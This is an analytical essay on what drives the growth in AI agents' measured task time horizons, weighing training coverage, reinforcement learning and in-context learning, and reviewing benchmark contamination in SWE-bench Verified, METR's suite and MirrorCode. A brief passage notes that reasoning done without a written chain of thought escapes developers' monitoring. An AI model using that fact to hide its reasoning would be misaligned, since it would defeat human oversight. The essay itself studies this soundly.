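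Better evidence comes from comparing domains. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Patel, 2026) asks why models have improved so slowly at operating ordinary websites and applications. A program can check whether an agent ordered the right item, just as it can check code. But developers can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would block them, and building realistic copies of websites takes a lot of work. If progress came mainly from a general ability to learn, it should depend less on how easily developers can set up practice. But Patel mentions other possible causes, including a shortage of good visual training data and how much of the context window video takes up.

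Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar imbalance within software. Its author expected that by the end of 2026 models would have horizons of years to decades on tasks that are easy to check and need little new thinking.

### Has learning from data become more efficient?

Patel's other evidence concerns how much data models need. A person hears or reads perhaps 200 million words while growing up, whereas frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Larger models need less data, but Patel argues that size alone cannot close the gap. The Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, describes a model's average prediction error as

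*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. When developers divide computing power between the two in the best way, the second term is about 0.82 times the third. An infinitely large model would have no second term, so the third could grow by a factor of 1.82 without increasing the error. That would reduce the data needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. The gap between models and people is many thousands of times larger.

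Some researchers also think that better data accounts for most of what the field calls algorithmic progress. Millidge argues this in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, and Epoch AI considers it possible in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a study from Patel's podcast, tested the idea by training small models with every combination of data and model designs from different years. In these tests, improvements in data between 2019 and 2025 made training 12 times more efficient, and improvements in model design made it 3.7 times more efficient.

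These results support the coverage view less than they seem to. The study tests only pretraining, at a tiny fraction of the scale of frontier models, and relies mostly on multiple-choice questions. Patel also said in November that data improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text. Filtering removes material, so a model can learn more from a filtered dataset that covers fewer subjects.

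Most importantly, a model that learns slowly in training may still learn quickly during a task. AI companies are betting that a model trained on millions of varied tasks will pick up general methods, such as forming a hypothesis, testing it and trying something else when it fails. In the earlier formula, such training would raise *q* as well as lower *m*. Patel presented this case fairly in June and agreed that models were getting better at learning within a session. One reader of the December essay suggested that varied environments might improve models' agency as pretraining improved their common sense.

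Patel considers it an open question how far such training carries over to other work. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was more pessimistic, telling the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Patel also points to a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. If practice doesn't fully carry over from short contexts to long ones, it may carry over even less from coding to running a business. Amodei's remark is weak evidence for this at best, since he was explaining a technical problem with long texts.

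### A one-time boost from reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning caused the faster growth in horizons since 2024, the pace might not last. Developers at first used only a small share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, so for a while they could increase that share quickly. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the share started at 1% and that total computing power for training grows fourfold each year. The amount used for reinforcement learning could grow fortyfold a year for two years, but by then it would take up the whole total and could grow only fourfold a year.

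A boost of this kind would permanently lengthen horizons but only temporarily speed up their growth. After two years of doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would be about nine times longer than after two years of doubling every seven months. If growth then returned to the slower rate, models would stay nearly two years ahead of the old trend.

There is good reason to expect diminishing returns from reinforcement learning. Ord points out in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that a model may write more than 10,000 tokens in an attempt and then receive only a pass-or-fail signal, which is at most one bit of information. Longer tasks require more compute for each bit. Patel's December essay also cites Ord's estimate that matching the gain from one GPT generation to the next would take roughly a million times more reinforcement-learning compute.

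The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. The Information reported a doubling time of 3.6 months for the latest models, which is close to what METR measured in January for models since 2024 and far shorter than the original seven months. Forecasters who expected growth to return to the old rate in 2026 were wrong, but those who expected the boost to run out in 2027 could still be right.

Other sources of progress may also have offset a fading boost. In an essay of 13 November, Patel cites METR's finding, after three months inside Anthropic, that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought AI's contribution to research and development probably explained most of the acceleration. If models can now build training environments themselves, coverage could keep growing quickly after the initial increase in spending ends. The trend is therefore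 stronger evidence against a one-time boost than against the coverage explanation as a whole.

### Critics of METR's choice of tasks

A benchmark whose tasks suit current training will show faster progress than a broader one. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis raised this objection in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025). They noted that METR tested only software tasks and thought it likely that developers had been producing extra training data aimed at software benchmarks. They also argued that one reasonable set of word-counting and question-answering tasks might give GPT-4 a horizon of 30 seconds, while another might give it 20 minutes. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Marcus offered a different explanation, attributing much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and to software that checks the model's work. Better tools can raise scores even if training has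 taught the model nothing new.

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that about a third of the HCAST tasks have public solutions, so models may have seen the answers in training. He also cites METR's review of recordings of 50 human attempts, which found that people spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things such as how to set up port forwarding, a networking technique. A model that learned these things in training can skip that step.

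METR's engineers also solved some problems from their own codebase 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors did. If training gave a model a similar advantage, its measured horizon could grow by the same factor, equivalent to 8 to 15 months of growth at the recent rate, without any improvement in its ability to learn. The engineers may also have been stronger programmers than the contractors, so familiarity may not explain the whole difference. The comparison shows how large an effect broader training could have, but doesn't measure how much of the actual rise it caused.

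Witkin goes too far in concluding that the graph shows almost nothing about progress towards replacing human workers. One reader responded that some critics seemed to have been wrong to expect the exponential trend only in software, citing a July 2025 METR follow-up that found trends of similar shape in several other domains. The rise is therefore unlikely to be an accident of METR's task selection. These trends are less of a problem for the coverage explanation, since developers also buy training data for law, finance and office work. Coverage would be a weaker explanation for progress in work that developers cannot easily rehearse, such as Patel's examples of winning elections and building a business from scratch.

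## The case that models learn more during the task

Some of the facts an agent needs are specific to its task, so no training data can contain them. For example, if a programmer added a bug to a company's own code last week, the agent has to find the bug before it can fix it. People who credit in-task learning for the rise in time horizons think newer models are much better at finding such facts and building on them. In terms of the invented agents, they think *q*, the chance of filling a gap during a task, has risen.

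### How a model with fixed weights takes in something new

A model's weights stay the same during a run, but its input keeps changing. Each new token depends on everything in the context window, so a line of program output that arrived a minute ago can affect the next step as much as the original instructions do. Researchers call this in-context learning. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li and Campbell (2025) found that a model given instructions or examples forms an internal representation of the task. Researchers can transfer this representation to another copy of the model that hasn't seen the full prompt. It appears only at certain tokens, while a simpler record of the type of task persists throughout the context.

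Suppose an agent has to find out why a shop's billing program sometimes charges customers twice. It reads the source files and sees nothing obviously wrong. It guesses that the program repeats a payment when the network is slow, but when it simulates a slow connection in a test, it gets a single charge and drops the guess. It then finds in the logs that every double charge happened around midnight. It suspects that two scheduled jobs overlap, runs them together and reproduces the fault. Its weights haven't changed, but its context now contains a rejected hypothesis, a pattern in the logs and a confirmed cause, and it can use all three when writing the fix.

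A long run produces more text than the context window can hold, so the agent needs ways to keep what matters. Anthropic's developer documentation describes three. In compaction, the model summarizes its context and continues from the summary. Tool-result clearing deletes old output that the agent could fetch again but keeps the record of the request. With a memory tool, the agent writes notes to outside storage and reads them later. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compacts its context, it keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and the five most recently opened files, according to *Anthropic Context Engineering*. The workspace also preserves information. A test that the agent wrote in the first hour can catch the same fault in the tenth, even if the agent has no record of writing it.

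Information can get lost at each of these steps. If a summary leaves out the rejected guess about slow connections, for example, the agent may test it again. Learning over a long run therefore depends partly on judging what to keep, and newer models seem to do this better. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) covers notes that Claude models keep between sessions, which is continual learning but requires the same judgment. A Chinese news report on this work, *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), gives results for the game Pokémon Red. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 files in 10,000 steps, recording battles, items and characters indiscriminately, and won one badge. Claude Fable 5 kept nine files of plans, strategies and tested rules and won four badges. Claude Opus 5.5 finished the game. On a set of database questions, Sonnet 4.6 recorded only untested guesses about its wrong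 answers, while Opus 5 stored rules it had verified.

Newer models may be better players, and training data probably includes many guides to such a famous game, so the badges don't show how much the notes helped. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, recommends comparing an agent with an identical one whose memory the tester wipes between tasks. Good notes also help only if the agent sees them at the right time. Lorica describes an agent framework that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but loaded only six notes before each task. It loaded the right rule on just 40 of the 154 occasions when that rule would have helped.

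### Facts that training cannot supply

The structure of long tasks provides a more general argument. METR's typical long task is debugging a system in which each fix exposes the next problem. Suppose there are four faults, each with eight equally plausible causes. An agent that ignored its test results would have to guess all four causes at once, from 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations, while an agent that used them could fix one fault at a time and would need at most 32 attempts. A model that has learned in training what usually goes wrong can shorten the list of plausible causes, but it can't know from training which cause applies here. An agent that regularly completes such tasks in a reasonable number of attempts must be using what it finds along the way.

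This also limits how far training coverage alone can raise the time horizon. In the earlier formula, a task needs one piece of knowledge for every τ minutes of human time. Suppose that a share *h* of those pieces are facts about the particular task, which the agent can only discover, and that it discovers each with probability *q*. Even if training covers everything else and the agent makes no execution errors, its horizon can't exceed

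*H*ₘₐₓ = τ ln 2 / (−*h* ln *q*)

With τ at 30 minutes, *h* at 0.2 and *q* at 0.75, the limit is about six hours. To reach a 40-hour work week, *q* would have to rise to about 0.96. But the result depends heavily on *h*, the share of pieces specific to the task, and the value used here is invented. If *h* were only 3%, a *q* of 0.75 would allow a 40-hour horizon. The argument shows that agents must do some in-task learning, but how much of the trend this learning explains depends on how many facts the tasks require agents to discover.

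### Long context in place of continual learning

Some laboratory leaders go further and think in-context learning could do much of what continual learning would. In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*, Amodei compared it to human learning on the job, but "a little weaker and a little short term". A person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens, which a model can take in at once. Amodei thought this ability and the broad knowledge from training might together be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He also thought Anthropic or others had a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, but that most of the economic effect could come without it.

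Amodei's main example was software, where a new engineer might need six months to understand a large codebase but a model can read it into its context. He said that Claude Code users seldom complain about its lack of experience at their company. Patel replied that code is a special case because a codebase is already a written memory of the project. For other jobs, such as editing Patel's videos, Amodei said an AI could study past episodes, viewers' comments and the history of edits, and ask the staff questions. This would work only to the extent that an editor's skill can be learned from such records, and Patel and Amodei disagree about that.

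Months of experience would also need a longer context. If a worker reads 30,000 tokens a day, a million tokens cover about a month and 500 days require 15 million. Amodei considers this an engineering problem that requires training models on longer texts and finding room on chips for the intermediate results a model stores for every token. Epoch AI has estimated that context lengths were growing 30-fold a year. But Patel said they had stayed in roughly the same range for about two years after reaching 128,000 tokens in 2023. The million tokens Amodei mentioned are about eight times that, so growth over that period was far below Epoch AI's rate.

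A model must also be able to use what it has read. *CL-bench* (2026) tests this with 1,899 tasks that require knowledge found only in the accompanying text. GPT-5.1, the best model at the time, solved 23.7% of them. A model can score this low while meeting most of the criteria, because each task has about 17 and *From Context to Skills* (2026) counts a task as solved only if the answer meets all of them. A model that independently met each criterion 92% of the time would solve only about a quarter. GPT-5.1 is also several generations old, so its score is a poor guide to what current models can do.

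OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rejects the idea that developers have neglected continual learning. In a spring 2026 interview, The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he said that people had been excited about GPT models since GPT-3 because the models could learn in context, and that reinforcement learning was meant to make them do so more efficiently. Amodei also denied that Anthropic's training environments were meant to teach every skill one by one. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text and generalized poorly, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to generalize. Amodei expects broader reinforcement learning to have the same effect. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) provide some support for this on a very small scale in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*.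 They found that toy models can learn in context through two kinds of internal circuit, and that the diversity of the training data influences which one prevails.

Pachocki also expected horizons to lengthen without much more reinforcement learning, because pretraining makes models more consistent and better at recognizing good partial results. This reasoning fits the execution explanation at least as well as it fits in-task learning.

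Other researchers are less sure that current methods are enough. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Beren Millidge said that if AI had not transformed the world by 2036, the likeliest technical reason would be that models generalized poorly and continual learning remained unsolved. He thought this unlikely because models already generalize from reinforcement learning. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, agreed about the risk and added that models may not check their own work well enough. This would limit learning during a task, because an agent that can't recognize a wrong conclusion will build on it. 杨 describes a case in which Claude noted down the wrong location for a building in Pokémon and kept walking into the same trap. It escaped only after comparing its notes with the game log in a separate review.

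The strongest opposition comes from people building alternatives. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to develop agents that never stop learning from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that an agent has to keep updating its approximations because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. The founders of Engram, another start-up, describe their models as "always training" in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. All of these people have a commercial interest in their view, as Amodei and Pachocki do in theirs. Learning in context and updating weights may also help each other. Chan suggested in a 2026 ICML talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, that a model that recognizes its current task from context could update its weights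 more selectively and so forget less.

### What models can do without written reasoning

Researchers can estimate how much a model depends on the work it does at run time by removing some of it. A reasoning model normally writes a chain of thought, a text in which it works through the problem, before answering. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a June 2026 study also known as Think Fast, measures what models can do without one. The study is mainly about safety, since developers can't monitor reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

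The study uses 43 benchmarks, including arithmetic, exam questions, chess puzzles and predicting what a program will output. Most require the model to answer in a single token. The researchers compared models' success with the time people typically need and estimated a 50% time horizon, as METR does. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, with a confidence interval from just under one minute to about an hour. Horizons measured this way have doubled roughly every year since 2019.

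By contrast, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days for agents that can reason and use tools. Over seven years, a horizon that doubles yearly doubles seven times (a factor of 128), while one that doubles every 196 days doubles about thirteen times (a factor of more than 8,000). Nearly half of the agents' doublings therefore have no counterpart in the results without reasoning. At the recent agentic rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the share is about 70%. If training had only given models more answers they could produce immediately, the two horizons should have grown at a similar pace. Most of the recent growth therefore seems to depend on what models do during the task, though the two sets of tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

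This work doesn't have to involve learning. A person who knows long division still needs paper for large numbers, but they learn nothing about division by using it. Written reasoning also gives a model more computation. In later tests of GPT-6 Astra, again without written reasoning, researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt for each competition mathematics problem. Accuracy rose from 77% to nearly 90%, even though the numbers were unrelated to the problem, so a gain from written reasoning doesn't show that the model discovered anything. Broader training may also teach procedures that a model can use only when it has room to carry them out, so the coverage explanation can account for some of the run-time growth too.

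Astra's results also make the slow yearly trend less certain. It scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which left too few difficult tasks to estimate its horizon reliably. The researchers' best guess was 15 to 40 minutes, or 5 to 13 times the horizon of GPT-5.5, released only months earlier. To get a usable curve, they assumed that Astra would fail every question on ten imaginary benchmarks with longer tasks, an assumption that may be too pessimistic. Models may now do much more in a single pass, in which case less of the latest growth depends on written reasoning.

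Better in-context learning, as well as greater coverage, may explain why models improve without written reasoning. On ARC-AGI-2, where each puzzle requires the model to infer a rule from a few examples, accuracy without written reasoning rose from 1% for GPT-5.5 to 55% for Astra. Practice on similar puzzles may have helped, but inferring a new rule from examples is in-context learning. The horizon measured without reasoning therefore does not isolate stored knowledge either.

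### Where retrieval ends and learning begins

The main objection to this view is that finding a fact in a file and applying a known technique to it is just retrieval followed by recombination. In the billing example, the agent already knew from training how to read logs, suspect overlapping jobs and reproduce a fault, and only the facts about this shop were new. Byrnes, who takes learning to mean acquiring new ways of thinking, would say the agent learned nothing.

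But by that standard, much of what people learn in a new job wouldn't count as learning either. That probably includes part of what made METR's engineers faster than outside contractors on METR's codebase.

*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), a paper on in-context learning, distinguishes task retrieval, in which examples activate something the model already knows, from task learning, in which the model infers a new rule from them. Earlier experiments found that examples with wrong labels can still improve a model's performance, presumably because they help it recognize a familiar task. A researcher can test for learning with a task whose rules conflict with the model's training, such as one that uses a software library in which a familiar command does something unusual. An agent that relies on training will keep assuming the command works as usual, while one that learns will change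 its approach and apply the new rule elsewhere.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that open-weight models often failed to use new meanings defined in their context, even when their internal states encoded those meanings. The best proprietary reasoning models of the time were also unreliable at this. A model may therefore internally represent a new fact from its context without being able to act on it.

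An agent can reasonably be said to learn during a task, rather than recombine pretrained knowledge, when it reaches a conclusion that none of its sources states and then uses it on a new problem.

| What the agent does | How to classify it |
|---|---|
| Uses a command it knows from training | Recombination |
| Reads a server's address in a file and connects to it | Retrieval, or in-task learning only in a minimal sense |
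| Works out an undocumented rule from rejected requests and follows it in later ones | In-task learning |
| Develops an unfamiliar debugging method and uses it on later faults | In-task learning of a new skill, which comes closest to Byrnes's standard |

The billing agent is a borderline case. It has to infer that the jobs overlap, because no single log entry shows this, but it uses that conclusion only to fix the fault it was investigating. If it then checked the shop's other nightly jobs for the same problem, the case would count as learning. A researcher could test how much the conclusion mattered by deleting it from the agent's context and notes before the next problem. If the agent then needed more attempts, it had learned something useful from its earlier work. Benchmarks such as EdgeBench and EBR-bench measure this kind of improvement with experience.

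## Whether contaminated benchmarks inflate the scores

A model trained on a benchmark's answers can score well without broad knowledge or any learning during the task. For example, Django, a Python framework for building websites, once had a bug that let usernames end in a line break. A model might fix this bug because it memorized the solution, a small change to one text pattern. It might not have retained the solution but have learned enough about Django in training to open the right file immediately. Or it might have learned nothing about Django's internals but enough about Python and text patterns to fix such a bug in any program.

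In the narrow sense, contamination means that the model has memorized the solution. Familiarity with Django is less suspect, since it would also help with the next Django bug, but it raises a model's score above what it would get on a company's own code. General knowledge of Python is an ordinary result of training. Contamination tests can detect memorized solutions and, with more difficulty, familiarity with a particular project or type of task, but not general knowledge, because it raises scores on old and new tasks alike.

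### Asking for details the prompt leaves out

Researchers can check whether a model has memorized answers by giving it too little information to work them out. Most such tests have used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects. In a normal run, the agent gets the project's code from before the fix and the issue text, usually a bug report, and hidden tests check its solution. Epoch AI describes the benchmark as mainly a test of simple bug fixes in well-known projects.

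Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models only the project's name and the issue text. The models had to name the file that needed changing, and an answer counted as correct if the real fix had changed that file. OpenAI's o3 did best, naming the right file for 76% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. The paper's text and its chart disagree about two of the comparison groups:

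| Where the issues came from | Range across the ten models (text) | Range across the ten models (chart) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% | 60–76% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 57–71% | 57–71% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 50–68% | 43–59% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | below 53% | 46–56% |

The disagreement between the text and the chart affects what the result means. The text's figures show models doing better on new issues from the benchmark's projects than on issues from other projects, which suggests familiarity with the benchmark's projects. The chart's figures show them doing about equally well on both, which would mean their advantage is limited to the old issues.

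A second experiment in the paper supports the result in the chart. Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that each fix changed and asked the models to write them again without a specification. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in the model's version also appeared in the real one. For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on the other popular projects.

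Without such comparisons, overlap of this kind is weak evidence of contamination, because code is repetitive. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (2024) reports that models correctly predicted almost half of the five-token sequences even in new repositories. Models may also be able to guess file names, and some issues name the file. But when Liang and colleagues left out issues containing file paths or import statements, o3 still scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified and 47% on the other popular projects.

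Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, ran a similar quiz on two older Claude models. From the issue text alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named every changed file for 65% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified but for only 12 to 17% in three other sets. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because more than 80% of SWE-bench Verified tasks require changes to just one file (*RepoMirage*, 2026), which makes it easier to name every file. The model named at least one correct file for 73% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified and 34 to 43% in the other sets.

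Most of this gap disappeared when Prathifkumar and colleagues also supplied a list of the project's files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then named at least one correct file for 84% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified and 87% of those in a set from January 2025, but for only 69 to 74% in the other two sets. A working agent can list a project's files with one command, so remembering their names helps it less than the results without the list suggest.

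These quizzes can also show whether memory accounts for the improvement from one model to the next, which matters more here than any one score. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, file-naming accuracy in Liang and colleagues' chart rose by 13 points on SWE-bench Verified, 12 on the newer issues and 9 on the other projects. The gain was almost as large on newer issues as on old ones even though the newer model had clearly memorized more of the benchmark. Given the lines leading up to a fix, it reproduced at least part of the fix word for word in 31.6% of tasks, compared with 12.1% for the older model. However, the newer issues mostly date from after the creation of SWE-bench, not after the training of Claude 4 Opus, so the model may have seen some of them too.

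### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two connected reasons for stopping: faulty tests and contamination.

Even a vague memory can help a model when the tests require something the task description leaves out. OpenAI's engineers examined 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails, while a model that remembers the original fix knows which name to use. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these require a parameter called `edit_only`,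 and in its written reasoning the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

To look for contamination more broadly, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. GPT-5 could see the fix and had 15 turns to find a prompt that would make the other model recite it, while a judge model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash recited the username bug described above and its fix, including the line numbers.

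If a model recalls a task's details in a quiz of this kind, that is strong evidence of memory, but a failure proves little because another prompt might have worked. OpenAI published examples but did not say how many tasks the models had memorized or how much this had raised their scores. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated how common memorization was by revealing each issue to a model piece by piece while human experts looked for correct details it had not yet been told. Every model they tested showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled actual code from the fix or details of the tests on more than 18%.

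The faulty tests also put a rough limit on what a model without such memories should score. OpenAI's 59.4% comes to 82 tasks. If these are impossible to solve from their descriptions, the limit is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best models had reached 80.9% by February. In June, Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, noted a reported score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, which would require passing at least 57 of the 82. OpenAI's reviewers may have been too strict, and a strong model may sometimes guess the name that a test expects. But gains this close to the top of the scale are very weak evidence of skill at fixing bugs.

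OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model that could reproduce a complete fix from memory. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are also broken. Faulty tests lower the scores of models that don't rely on memorized fixes, while contamination raises scores, so scores on a benchmark with both problems could be too high or too low.

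### Fresh tasks and disguised tasks

A model can't have memorized the solution to a problem that arose after its training, so some benchmarks regularly add new tasks. SWE-rebench, for example, collects recent issues from open-source projects. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of 110 SWE-rebench tasks from March 2026, all newer than the model.

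The whole difference can't be attributed to contamination, because the new tasks may be harder. New tasks also often come from well-known projects, so models can still benefit from knowing those projects. And the tasks don't stay new, since the next generation of models may train on them. Developers still find it useful to test on new tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that the company built a new security test, covering June to August 2026, because knowledge of older software vulnerabilities might have affected the model's results on existing tests.

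Researchers can avoid the problem of unequal difficulty by comparing a task with a disguised version of itself. Chen and colleagues disguised SWE-bench Verified by rewording the issues, renaming each project's files, functions and classes, reordering definitions within files, and rewriting the code around the bug so that it looked different but behaved the same. Django's class `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. Software translated the agent's commands back into the original names, so the same hidden tests could check the result.

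| Model | Solved, original | Solved, disguised | Increase in actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 116% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 81% |

Gemini's score probably fell more than it would have on the full benchmark, because Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Of the four steps, changing the names lowered the other three models' scores the most, by 6 to 7 points on its own. Rewording the issue lowered them by 2 points at most.

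Strange names could make a project harder for anyone, including a programmer who had never seen the original. *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026) reports that replacing the displayed file paths with aliases cut the accuracy of a small open model, Qwen2.5-14B, at finding faulty files from 62% to 42%. Part of that loss may come from preventing the model from using memorized associations between issues and files, but a path can also contain clues that would help a newcomer.

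Chen and colleagues tried to rule this out by disguising the March 2026 tasks in the same way. GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.3% of the 110 tasks, the same as before. But that is only 19 tasks, and a loss in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been just four or five, which chance could easily hide. The agent's behavior is better evidence. The disguise increased the number of actions it took by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the new tasks, so the agent had probably been relying on familiar names in the old tasks.

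Even without these names, the models kept between three-quarters and nine-tenths of their original scores. They took more actions, and more than 80% of the extra ones went into exploring the code. On one Django issue, an agent needed 37 actions in the original project and 217 in the disguised one, but reached the same fix. Working out the fix by reading and experimenting, without the names as a shortcut, is at least a modest form of in-task learning. However, the disguise left Python and outside libraries unchanged, so the agent could still use the rest of its programming knowledge.

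### Close copies that filters miss

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for text that matches the benchmark, which misses problems restated in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and Grietzer (2026) searched the training corpus of Olmo, an open model, for these restatements. They found restatements of 76% of the problems in a test set of CodeForces programming-contest problems and of every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises.

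They then trained models on restated versions of some benchmark problems and tested them on other problems from the same benchmark. Accuracy rose by up to 22 percentage points in controlled experiments, and by 10 to 11 points when restated problems were as rare as in realistic training data. The effect varied by benchmark. The gains mostly did not carry over to other benchmarks of similar skills, and training on problems that were only related in topic brought no such gain.

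The models had learned something they could use on new problems, but mostly on problems in one benchmark's style. This makes contamination harder to separate from coverage. It also means that removing every leaked task may not be enough, because having seen those tasks can raise a model's scores on the remaining ones.

### Public and private tasks in METR's suite

The task suite behind METR's time horizons doesn't include SWE-bench Verified, so that benchmark's problems don't automatically affect them. Most of METR's tasks are unpublished. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), both the task and a solution are public for 34 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. The 34 consist of one of the 66 very short tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks. The HCAST share, 18%, is lower than the one-third share that Witkin criticized.

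To guard against leaks, METR asks people not to train on its public tasks and stores the RE-Bench solutions in compressed files, which web scrapers are less likely to pick up. METR says that when it tests open models on private tasks, it uses only hosting providers that keep no data.

None of this can guarantee secrecy. The pseudonymous contributor abstractapplic, who wrote one private task, points out in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025) that METR couldn't know if a contributor had reused a task's ideas elsewhere. The post also argues that later training sets can only contain more of the benchmark than earlier ones. Leaks would therefore help newer models most and make the trend look too steep.

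Two analyses have compared public with private tasks. When METR used only the private tasks, most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by 5 to 10%. The main exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The 80% horizons changed more, and those of many recent models fell.

Nearly all of this drop came from four RE-Bench tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded on them in 0 to 50% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100%. The jump could mean that solutions had leaked, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. RE-Bench tasks reward repeated improvement of a program, which Opus 4.6 also does well elsewhere. METR took the drop mainly to show how much a few tasks can affect a result. The lower figure is well inside the original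 confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

The earlier analysis, by abstractapplic, used the original suite. At first, keeping only the fully private HCAST tasks seemed to delay month-long horizons by about a decade. METR researchers replied that this had also removed the unpublished tasks that take under a minute, without which the oldest models succeed at nothing. With those tasks restored, the delay shrank to half a year using all models, or two years using only models since GPT-4o. Thomas Kwa of METR found a doubling time of roughly eight months on a similar selection, close to the original seven, but the error bars were very wide because there were only 32 fully private HCAST tasks.

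Comparing scores on public and private tasks would not reveal whether models had practiced on the same type of task. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the topic of every task is public, so a developer could train on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. The best models in 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and the suite had only 14 tasks in that range. One reader replied that the trend also includes six years of earlier results. The soft-contamination experiments make the concern about training on similar problems more serious, because practice on restated versions of METR's public tasks could also improve scores on the private ones. The comparison would then show no difference even though both scores were too high.

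### Rebuilding programs without the source code

The strongest evidence on contamination in very long tasks comes from Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR. Agents have to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs include command-line utilities, programming-language interpreters and biology tools.

The agent can read the program's documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original program on any input to see the output. It has no internet access. Its own version must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests. The agent sees only about two-thirds of these in advance, so it can't pass them all by storing the answers. Epoch AI runs the finished program in an environment that doesn't contain the original, so the agent can't submit a program that just calls the original.

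Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. The rebuilt version passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that the same work would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks.

Gotree and most of the other programs are open source, so models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorization. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no signs of it and failed on others that did. Epoch AI concluded that memorization did not dominate the results, but could not rule out that it helped.

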